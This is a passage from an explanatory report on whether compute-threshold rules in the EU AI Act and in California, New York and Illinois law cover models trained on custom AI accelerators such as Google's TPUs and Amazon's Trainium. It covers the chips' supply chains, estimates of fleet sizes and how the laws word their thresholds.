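# Do compute-threshold rules capture custom AI accelerators?

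## What do compute thresholds count, and what is a custom AI accelerator?

A compute threshold is an amount of arithmetic used in training, above which a legal duty or presumption applies to an AI model or its developer. The developer may have to notify a government, test the model for dangerous capabilities or report incidents, for example. The United States introduced the first threshold in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required notice of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, but by then the European Union had adopted its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities".

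Worked examples in the debate about compute-threshold rules usually use Nvidia's graphics processors. Google, Amazon and other AI companies also train models on their own chips, which outside firms help design and contract manufacturers produce. Whether the rules cover that training depends on what each rule counts.

### Training compute

To train a model, a computer repeatedly runs data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train one model, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations (floating point is the format computers use to store numbers with a fractional part). Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of notable models, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It counts operations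 equally however many bits the chip uses for each number, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers.

FLOP/s, unlike FLOP, measures a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. The total compute is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's rated speed, the seconds they ran, and their utilisation, which is the share of the rated speed that a real training run achieves.

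There is no agreed rule on where training begins and ends. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase of training on a large, broad body of data. The EU Act also counts later steps such as fine-tuning.

### Why lawmakers chose it

A legislator who wants to single out the most capable models needs a measure, preferably one that a developer can state before the model exists. Compute meets that condition, unlike capability test scores, which require a finished model. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, points out that a developer can calculate it from the planned architecture and the amount of data, and that companies have to do this anyway because a large run occupies tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars.

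Compute has also tracked capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls as its training compute grows along with its data and parameters. Developers have invested heavily on this basis, and the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Practical abilities rise less smoothly. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its early models could hardly add or multiply, and performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring rather than to a sudden change in the model. Nobody can determine a model's exact abilities from its compute, so both Heim and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* treat a threshold as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

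Heim adds some practical advantages of compute thresholds. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold usually ends up with a weaker model, which makes evasion less useful. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs roughly ten times as much as one of 10²⁵, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. A cloud company can also check how much compute a customer has used without learning how the customer's model works.

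Critics doubt that a count of operations is a good proxy for capability or risk, for reasons unrelated to hardware. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) lists data quality, optimisation after training, model architecture and deployment context as relevant factors that the count leaves out.

### Accelerators, merchant and custom

An ordinary computer's central processor (CPU) is designed to handle many kinds of task. Training a model mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. The cells of the resulting grid do not depend on one another, so a chip can calculate many of them at the same time. An AI accelerator is a chip built for this purpose, with a great many arithmetic units working side by side. The benefit first became clear with graphics processing units (GPUs). In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to teach a network to recognise cats in images; a year later,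 according to Cohere, another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Nvidia and AMD design merchant GPUs, which anyone with the money (and, for some countries, a licence) can buy on the open market. A custom accelerator is designed around one company's needs. Google designed the latest generation of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) with its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes shaping the silicon, network, software and model architecture to fit one another. Amazon's Trainium is another custom accelerator. Engineers also call custom accelerators ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits) or XPUs.

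A custom accelerator is designed for a particular company, but other companies may also train on it. Google built TPUs for its own computing needs, then rented them out through its cloud, and has now begun to sell them outside its cloud. *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) names Apple, Meta and Oracle among the clients. A developer with no chip programme can therefore train on custom accelerators. TPUs also do the same kind of arithmetic as GPUs, and a multiplication is one operation on either.

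### One chip's way to the data centre

Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, shows how many firms help produce a custom chip. The firms disclose their roles but rarely what they know about each other's business, so the statements below about what each firm knows are inferences from those roles.

Google sets the architecture, which covers how many arithmetic units the chip has, which number formats it handles and how it connects to neighbouring chips. According to the methodology of Epoch AI's chip-sales data, Broadcom, an American semiconductor company, then does the physical design, turning the architecture into a layout that a factory can make. Broadcom also manages supply, places the manufacturing orders and sells the finished TPUs to Google. Epoch AI estimates that one seventh-generation chip costs Broadcom between $4,600 and $5,500 to make and that Google pays about $12,000 for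 it. A firm in this role, called a design partner, must know the chips' full specifications and knows how many it has ordered and sold, but it doesn't need to know what anyone trains on them.

A design partner such as Broadcom sometimes knows who the end user is and roughly how large the installation will be. Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors, announced an agreement to "develop and supply" future generations of TPUs for Google. It also disclosed that the AI developer Anthropic will obtain about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom from 2027.

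Broadcom places the orders with TSMC, the foundry in Taiwan that manufactures the processor dies. TSMC holds the layout and can count the wafers, and it probably has a good idea of whose chip it is making, even though Broadcom is its customer. The rated speed is harder for TSMC to determine, because it depends on the clock rate and on how the arithmetic units work together, so TSMC may have to rely on the customer's figure.

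Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. They know how many stacks they have sold and to whom, but they know less about which chips the stacks end up in, since GPUs and custom accelerators use the same kind of memory.

A packager then joins the parts into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Ironwood consists of two compute dies and eight stacks of HBM, according to Google's (2025) Hot Chips slides. TSMC also packages TPUs, using a process called CoWoS. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects new TPUs from the ninth generation on to use Intel's packaging instead, according to UDN's Taiwanese news report *Google壯大搶輝達地盤 TPU出貨看到2029年 聯發科、博通受惠*. The packager handles every unit, so it has a more accurate count of the chips than one could get from wafers, which contain some faulty dies. Broadcom's *Form 10-K* (2025)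 names TSMC, ASE, Foxconn, Amkor and Siliconware as assembly and test contractors for its products in general.

*Segment Information*, a note to Broadcom's accounts, states that title and control of most of the company's products pass to the customer in Penang, Malaysia, and that the goods travel on from there. The note does not specifically mention TPUs, but if they take the same route, they are sold in a country that may have neither the chip's designer nor the data centre that will use it. Other contractors build the chips into servers and racks. Analysts in UDN's *Google TPU v8放量倒數！台廠供應鏈迎新一波 AI 商機* name Celestica as the main assembler of systems and racks for the eighth generation.

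Finally, Google installs and connects the racks. The chips cannot perform any of the operations that a training threshold counts until this step. Google can log which chips ran, for how long and for whom. When it rents TPUs to another developer, it still knows the customer's name and the hours used, but not necessarily the model. When it sells the chips outright, the buyer holds that record, and Google knows about as much about their use as Broadcom does.

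Amazon owns a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and keeps more of the work in-house, with Marvell and Alchip as outside partners. Google has been adding partners too. The Taiwanese firm MediaTek joined Broadcom for the eighth generation of TPUs, which Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* describes as a pair, the 8t for training and the 8i for running finished models. Sources disagree about which firm designed which chip. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) links Broadcom with the 8t and MediaTek with the 8i, whereas both UDN reports have it the other way round. The UDN reports are more detailed, with separate order forecasts for each chip, but they rest on analysts' research, and heise online's account rests on hearsay. By August 2026, Liu (2026) reported in *Google's TPU v10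 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* that the list of partners was growing further. An outsider therefore cannot safely assume from the name "TPU" which firm did the physical design.

### Rules for models, clusters and chips

Lawmakers can apply a rule to the model, the cluster or the chip, and the same hardware counts quite differently under each.

A chip rule covers chips based on their specifications. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists Ironwood's rated speed as 2,307 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 4,614 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Shorter number formats usually allow higher speeds, so comparing chips by speed requires knowing the format. US export controls account for this by using total processing performance (TPP), the rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the format. For Ironwood, both formats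 give a TPP of about 36,900. A rule can use TPP to define an AI accelerator without naming any manufacturer. For example, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, counts every chip with a TPP of at least 4,000 and at least 4 TPP per unit of die area. A chip rule can apply before anyone has trained anything, and the duty naturally falls on those who make, sell or ship the chip.

A cluster is a set of accelerators on a network fast enough for them to train one model together. A cluster rule counts the operations per second that the whole set could perform, and the duty falls on whoever owns or runs the machines. Heim notes that Executive Order 14110 contained a cluster rule as well as a threshold for models. Google links up to 9,216 Ironwood chips into what it calls a pod, and Google's *Ironwood* gives the pod's speed as 42.5 exaFLOP/s, or 42.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.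 The announcement compares this with 1.7 exaFLOP/s for El Capitan, then the world's largest supercomputer, but the pod's figure is for 8-bit numbers and the supercomputer's is for 64-bit numbers. A cluster rule has to state a number format to exclude such mismatches.

A model rule counts all the operations that went into one model and places the duty on the developer. If a full Ironwood pod trained a model with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, an illustrative figure, it would pass 10²⁵ operations in about 14 days and 10²⁶ in about four and a half months. A quarter of the pod would take about 54 days to reach 10²⁵, and the rule would still cover the resulting model. A single chip would take more than three centuries. A company could also use a whole pod for a year to train small models that each stay far below the threshold, even though the cluster would be just as large.

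A training run can therefore escape one kind of rule and fall under another. Evidence that an export rule covers TPUs does not show that the AI Act covers a model trained on them, or the reverse.

The usual unit for comparing fleets of different chips is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 GPU. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) takes the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second ("dense" leaves out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros), divides it by the same figure for the H100, and multiplies by the number of chips. For a chip that does not support 8-bit numbers, it uses the chip's 16-bit speed instead. One Ironwood chip comes to about 2.3 H100-equivalents and a full pod to roughly 21,000, while one of Amazon's Trainium2 chips comes to about two thirds of an H100-equivalent. Because the unit measures peak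 capacity, two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can put very different amounts of training compute into a model if one runs for longer or at a higher utilisation.

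## How much computing power comes from custom accelerators, and how well is it known?

At the end of 2025, custom accelerators probably provided about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. This combines Epoch AI's estimates for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it has, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which sells them to Google. TPUs make up about four fifths of the custom total, so a 10% error in the TPU estimate would change that total by about 8%.

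### The main programmes

In the table below, the details of OpenAI's chip come from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*, and most of the other details come from Epoch AI. "Inference" means running a finished model to answer users' requests. A dash marks a detail missing from these sources.

| Chip | Owner | Design partner | Foundry | Main use | Outside customers |
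|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google | Broadcom, joined by MediaTek for the eighth generation | TSMC | Training and inference | Anthropic and other cloud customers; direct buyers from 2026 |
| Trainium | Amazon | Marvell and Alchip, alongside Amazon's own Annapurna Labs | TSMC | Training and inference | Chiefly Anthropic, through Amazon's cloud |
| Maia | Microsoft | – | – | – | – |
| MTIA | Meta | Broadcom | – | – | None known; Meta has no cloud business |
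| Jalapeño | OpenAI | Broadcom | TSMC | Inference | – |
| Ascend | Huawei | – | TSMC supplied processor dies until US controls tightened | – | Chinese companies |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon | – | SMIC (China) | – | Chinese companies |

The programmes differ greatly in size. Epoch AI estimates that Google received roughly 2 million TPUs in each of 2024 and 2025. Meta announced in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, but most of them are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has deployed some Maia chips, but there is little public information about them. Jalapeño is in mass production, but as long as OpenAI uses it only for inference, it adds nothing to any model's training compute.

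Huawei and Cambricon sell their chips to other companies, so their business is closer to Nvidia's than to Google's. They belong in the survey because they are the main Chinese alternatives to American chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, appears in the estimates as a customer that reportedly bought about 20,000 of the roughly 25,000 Siyuan 590 chips Cambricon produced in 2024. Epoch AI's overview of smaller chip programmes does not include a chip designed by ByteDance.

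### Sales, leases and a disputed partnership in 2026

Until the end of 2025, Google owned nearly every TPU, including those it rented out. Anthropic then ordered $21 billion worth of racks of Ironwood TPUs. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, confirmed the order, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic places $21 billion order for Google chips via Broadcom*.

Tan later spoke of 1 gigawatt of TPU capacity for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI divides this by about 1,700 watts per chip, which includes a share of the power used by surrounding equipment, and gets roughly 600,000 chips. Some analysts forecast that Broadcom will deliver over 4 million TPUs in 2026. If they are right, Anthropic will own between 10% and 20% of the year's production.

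Anthropic has also agreed to lease far more TPUs, as it disclosed in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Press accounts of the prospectus give different totals. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports $125.2 billion for a five-year lease of TPU capacity. The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner* puts Anthropic's five-year equipment leases with Broadcom at $161 billion. The larger figure may include agreements that Reuters left out, but neither article explains the difference of nearly $36 billion.

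In either case, the leases far exceed the capacity Anthropic had before. Broadcom expects to sell roughly 32 gigawatts of computing capacity through the start of 2028, and The Daily Upside attributes about half of it to Anthropic. That would be about 16 gigawatts, more than ten times the estimated capacity of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025.

The financing also separates the owner of the chips from the company that trains on them. Under a $63 billion deal, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will fund a new company that buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic from 2027. The source is UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune article. A cluster rule that puts duties on the owner would have to cover this new company, which neither designs chips nor develops AI models, while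 a model rule would still apply to Anthropic.

If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom has to cover part of the loss, up to about $43 billion. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs suit a narrower group of users than Nvidia's GPUs, so they would be harder to lease to someone else.

OpenAI's supposed manufacturing partnership with Samsung is much less certain. On 9 September, Reuters' *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* (2026) reported the cooperation after a press conference in Seoul, where Harrison Kim, the general manager of OpenAI Korea, had spoken of "joint production and research on the next-generation chips". Two days later, an OpenAI spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the company "did not announce plans to manufacture chips through Samsung" and that Kim had been referring to the existing relationship, which includes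 a letter of intent from the previous October.

TSMC is the only foundry known to make OpenAI's chips. Samsung could still get some of the work through Broadcom, OpenAI's design partner. In July, Samsung and Broadcom announced a partnership on manufacturing, memory and packaging that they value at over $200 billion through 2030.

### Shares of the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives shares for the end of 2025, before Anthropic's purchases could have much effect. Each share in the table is the estimate for one chip family divided by Epoch AI's total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

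| Chip family | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Over 13 million | About 65% |
| Google TPU | Almost 4 million | About 20% |
| AMD | About 1 million (to September) | About 5% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | About 0.9 million | About 5% |
| Huawei Ascend | About 0.7 million | About 4% |

TPUs and Trainium2 chips total about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's range for TPUs alone is 3.1 to 4.5 million, which would put the combined share between about 20% and 27%.

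Custom accelerators look more important if one counts chips instead of computing power. Nvidia's B200 provides about 2.5 H100-equivalents of computing power, nearly four times as much as a Trainium2. The Daily Upside cites a forecast by the research firm Omdia that custom chips will outsell GPUs by volume as soon as 2028. Even then, Nvidia could still supply most of the computing power.

Google is the largest owner of AI computing power, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total. Without its TPUs, it would have about 1 million. Google also buys Nvidia GPUs in large numbers, and an industry analyst quoted by Epoch AI believes it has too few TPUs to fill its data centres. Many of the world's TPUs therefore belong to a company that could also use GPUs for the same model.

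The five American companies with the largest data centres, often called hyperscalers, are Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle. Together they own 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to an analysis by Epoch AI. Their share is about two thirds, up from around 60%, according to an Epoch AI newsletter. The difference between these estimates is small compared with the uncertainty in the underlying chip counts.

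Chinese companies own just over 5%. That figure excludes chips smuggled past US export controls, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Counting the upper estimate would more than double the Chinese share.

### Owning chips and training models

A compute threshold for models applies to the developer, who may not own the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented computing power to the cloud company, so the Trainium2 chips that Anthropic rents count as Amazon's. In September, Epoch AI therefore published separate estimates of how much computing power developers use. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they used about 6.1 million,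 less than a third of the world total.

The figure for Google DeepMind could be between 1.0 and 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between its laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. So even an exact count of TPUs would not show how many Google uses to develop AI models.

Developers also use their chips for much besides training. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of its computing power for research and development went to experiments rather than final training runs. So we can't infer what fraction of the largest models developers trained on custom accelerators from the fact that these chips make up a quarter of the world's computing power.

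The share of computing power that comes from custom accelerators probably differs a lot between developers. OpenAI has relied mostly on Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that Trainium2 accounted for 35% to 70% of the electrical power of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, with TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs making up the rest. On these assumptions, custom accelerators probably accounted for more of that power than GPUs did.

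Anthropic's prospectus lists Trainium, TPUs and the GPUs of Nvidia and AMD, but doesn't give each one's share of Anthropic's computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The prospectus describes computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't break it down by training, research and serving customers. Tom's Hardware calculates that at least two thirds of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

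### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of TPUs

Outsiders can estimate the TPU fleet because Google buys the chips from a listed company that has to publish its revenue. In outline, Epoch AI's calculation is:

number of TPUs = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × share from custom accelerators × Google's share of that ÷ average price per TPU

In 2025 Broadcom took in about $20 billion from AI semiconductors, which include networking chips. Its executives have said that custom accelerators bring in 65% to 70% of this revenue. At 65%, they brought in about $13 billion.

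Broadcom doesn't say how much of that money came from Google. For 2024, Epoch AI could estimate Google's share by subtracting what Meta, the other main customer, paid. Meta disclosed spending about $987 million with Broadcom because Tan sits on Meta's board. That left roughly $7 to $7.5 billion for Google.

For 2025 the organisation had to use rougher methods. Google's capital spending rose by about 75%, and if its payments to Broadcom rose as fast, they reached $12 to $13 billion. Estimates that Google accounts for 90% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue give about $12 billion, and other analysts' figures range from $11 to $13 billion. The three results agree well, but they are less independent than they look because two come from analysts who may be using the same information.

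The price per chip is harder to find. Epoch AI adds up what Broadcom pays for the processor dies, the memory, the packaging and smaller parts such as the circuit board. It then assumes that Broadcom keeps about 60% of the selling price as gross profit, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%. The price is the production cost divided by one minus this margin. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%. At the higher margin, Google would get about 30% fewer chips for the same money.

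Which models Google bought matters even more. The next table shows what $12 billion would have bought at Epoch AI's median prices if Google had spent it all on one model.

| Model | Price | Chips for $12 billion | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5p | $6,000 | 2.0 million | 0.46 | 0.9 million |
| v6e | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 0.93 | 2.7 million |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.33 | 2.3 million |

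The estimated number of chips differs almost threefold depending on whether they are v6e or Ironwood, but the estimated computing power differs by only about a sixth, because Ironwood is both faster and more expensive. Broadcom's revenue is therefore better for estimating the computing power of recent TPUs than their number. A government with a registry of every chip could not use that revenue alone to check that the registry was complete. The estimate of computing power would also be far lower if the older v5p made up a larger share.

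Google doesn't publish its mix of chip models, so Epoch AI estimates it, relying heavily on conversations with experts and analysts. Epoch AI believes that production usually switches quickly from one model to its successor, although training chips and cheaper inference chips can be produced in parallel. Its January 2026 data estimated that Google bought about 2 million v6e chips and about 80,000 Ironwoods in 2025, up to early November. Chip prices are also disputed, and one research firm put Ironwood at $8,000. At that price, $12 billion would correspond to 1.5 million chips instead of 1 million.

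Epoch AI combines these uncertainties in a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The estimate is the median result, and the range excludes the lowest and highest 5% of results. For most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top is about twice the bottom.

The calculation will get harder for 2026 because Google is no longer the only buyer of TPUs and Broadcom is adding other customers for custom chips. If Google pays MediaTek for some of its eighth-generation chips, that money will not appear in Broadcom's revenue.

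Selling whole racks also makes the price per chip less clear. Dividing Anthropic's $21 billion order by the roughly 600,000 chips in a gigawatt gives $35,000 per chip, almost three times what Epoch AI estimates Google pays. The racks contain other equipment, and the order may cover more than the first gigawatt, but the order's value alone doesn't show how much each contributes to the difference.

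### How large the errors have been

Amazon's own figure showed that one estimate of its custom chips was almost 80% too high. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. It wrote in its data notes that it was relatively confident the number was above 2 million. On 5 February, Amazon announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed".

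Epoch AI's original estimate started from two large data centres in Indiana and Mississippi, which Amazon appears to have built mainly for Anthropic. Using satellite data and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI estimated that they held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. To estimate the total number of Trainium2 chips, it had to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at these sites and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. One version of this model gives a total of 1.9 million, with a range from 1.3 to 2.7 million.

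Amazon's figure lies just inside that range. If the estimate for the two sites is right, they held about three quarters of all Trainium2 chips, whereas the model implies a little over half. Epoch AI probably got the number at the two sites roughly right and overestimated the number elsewhere, which it couldn't observe. Amazon's figure is also uncertain because "landed" could mean delivered or already running, which Epoch AI thinks could shift the total by about 10%.

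The errors for Nvidia were smaller. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's revenue model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too few. The model may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation.

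Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two dies in each package separately. Counting dies would also double the figure for Ironwood, which has two compute dies, so chip counts from different companies are comparable only if they define a chip the same way.

Epoch AI's error for Nvidia was larger than its error for Amazon when measured in computing power. The missing 460,000 Blackwells amount to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 6% of the world total, while the 1.1 million surplus Trainium2 chips amount to about 0.7 million, or 4%.

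No company has published a figure that would allow the same test for TPUs. The error may be smaller than for Trainium2, because the calculation starts from Broadcom's reported revenue and the estimated prices for three older TPU models are close to another research firm's. But both firms could be wrong about prices in the same way, and a wrong guess about the mix of TPU models could go unnoticed for years.

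Estimates for Huawei's Ascend chips diverge more widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 chips, the investment research firm Bernstein 700,000 and the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis about 800,000. Epoch AI follows SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed, and suggests that the government may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Estimating Cambricon's sales takes much less guesswork, because the company disclosed in its annual report that it sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts small chips for other devices and estimates that about 110,000 were Siyuan 590s.

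### Estimates from electricity and spending

Revenue is less useful for estimating how much computing power a particular developer uses, so Epoch AI starts from electricity instead. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold, that would be enough to power about 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million, which is close to the power-based estimate. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, with estimates of 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

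The estimate for Anthropic starts from weaker evidence. Its figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The mix of chips has a modest effect on the estimate. A megawatt of Trainium2 chips provides about 750 H100-equivalents and a megawatt of TPUs or Nvidia GPUs roughly 980, so raising the assumed share of Trainium2 from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. Outsiders can therefore estimate a fleet's computing power reasonably well from its electricity, even when they are unsure which chips it contains. An error in the power figure would change the estimate more, and the model allows for anything between 1.0 and 1.9 gigawatts.

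Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, although it had about three quarters as much power, according to the memo. Epoch AI suggests that cheaper custom chips may explain some of the difference, or that Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year. Dividing a developer's spending by the hourly price of GPUs could therefore underestimate its compute if it trains on custom chips.

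### Chips the totals leave out

Epoch AI's totals leave out Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA and Intel's Gaudi chips, the products of smaller companies such as Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, as well as gaming GPUs. Epoch AI also did not model Amazon's Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. It believes the chip families it doesn't cover are "likely <10%" of the world's AI computing power, but describes its research on most of them as limited.

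Leaving them out makes little difference to the shares above, but it could matter more for a compute threshold. Ten per cent of the total would be 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 95 full Ironwood pods, each of which could pass 10²⁶ operations within months. A chip family can therefore add little to the world total and still be large enough to train a model above the threshold. Whether anyone could do so depends on how many of the chips are in one cluster, which sales figures don't show.

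### What an H100-equivalent hides

All these comparisons convert between chips using their peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because the leading AI companies now use them widely for training and inference. It warns that real performance can differ from the specifications.

One reason is that two chips with the same value in H100-equivalents can differ in memory speed and capacity. A chip with slow memory may spend much of its time waiting for data, and a chip with little memory has to spread a large model over more units. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Running a finished model often depends more on memory.

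A chip's performance also depends on the software that translates a model's calculations into instructions for the hardware. If that software is unstable or badly adapted to the chip, arithmetic units sit idle. H100-equivalents don't account for this, so a chip with poor software counts the same as an H100 with the same rated speed. This could be a particular problem for Chinese chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, but adds a caution about real performance.

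The choice of number format can also change the result. For most chips, halving the length of the numbers doubles the rated speed, so the choice makes little difference. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 is an exception, if its reported specifications are correct. At its 8-bit speed of 512 trillion operations per second, it equals 0.26 of an H100. At its reported 16-bit speed of 345 trillion, it equals about 0.35 of an H100, a third more, if the H100 runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones.

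The chips' specifications are sometimes uncertain. Published 16-bit speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the variant. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit speed for the 910C, Huawei's main chip in 2025, and assumed it was about twice the 16-bit speed.

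## Do the laws' thresholds depend on which chip is used?

As of October 2026, four laws use training compute to determine which AI models they cover: the EU's AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois. All four count arithmetic operations, and none names a manufacturer or chip family in its threshold. A model trained on TPUs therefore normally reaches the threshold after the same number of operations as one trained on Nvidia's GPUs. Models trained with integer operations, which some custom chips support, may be an exception, because the three states count those operations but the EU counts only floating-point ones.

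### The wording of the four thresholds

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to belong to this class when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training measured in floating point operations" exceeds 10²⁵ (activeMind.legal's reprint). Article 3(67) defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. The definition sets no minimum bit length and doesn't mention the hardware that performs the operation.

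Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption that the provider may try to rebut. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission describes the threshold as a way to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. Its guidelines use a much lower marker, also measured in FLOP, to help identify which models count as general-purpose: 10²³, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

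The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Here "computing power" means the total number of operations, though the phrase usually suggests speed. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

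A company becomes a "frontier developer" in California as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough compute to meet the 10²⁶-operation threshold. The law can therefore apply on the first day of a run, whether the chips are merchant GPUs or a custom design, and even if some of them have not yet been delivered.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same definition, almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Under the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

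Illinois followed on 6 July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The act repeats California's 10²⁶ threshold and its list of later training steps. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and the audits start in 2028.

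| Rule | Unit counted | Threshold | Hardware named in the definition | Compute figure for an authority | Who may check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Floating-point operations | More than 10²⁵ | None | Yes, in effect: notice with supporting evidence | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Integer or floating-point operations | More than 10²⁶ | None | No | Attorney General, through a civil action |
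| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Integer or floating-point operations | More than 10²⁶ | None | No, but a state office may add reporting duties | That office; Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | Integer or floating-point operations | More than 10²⁶ | None | No, but a state agency sets the disclosure form | That agency; Attorney General; auditors from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Integer or floating-point operations | More than 10²⁶ | None | Reports on training | US Commerce Department |

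The chips' location doesn't matter either. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so a model trained on TPUs in Iowa is covered once New Yorkers can use it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets all three state laws this way and concludes that they cover practically every major frontier developer in the world. It also says that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so more models exceed it.

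### Where the make of chip could have come in

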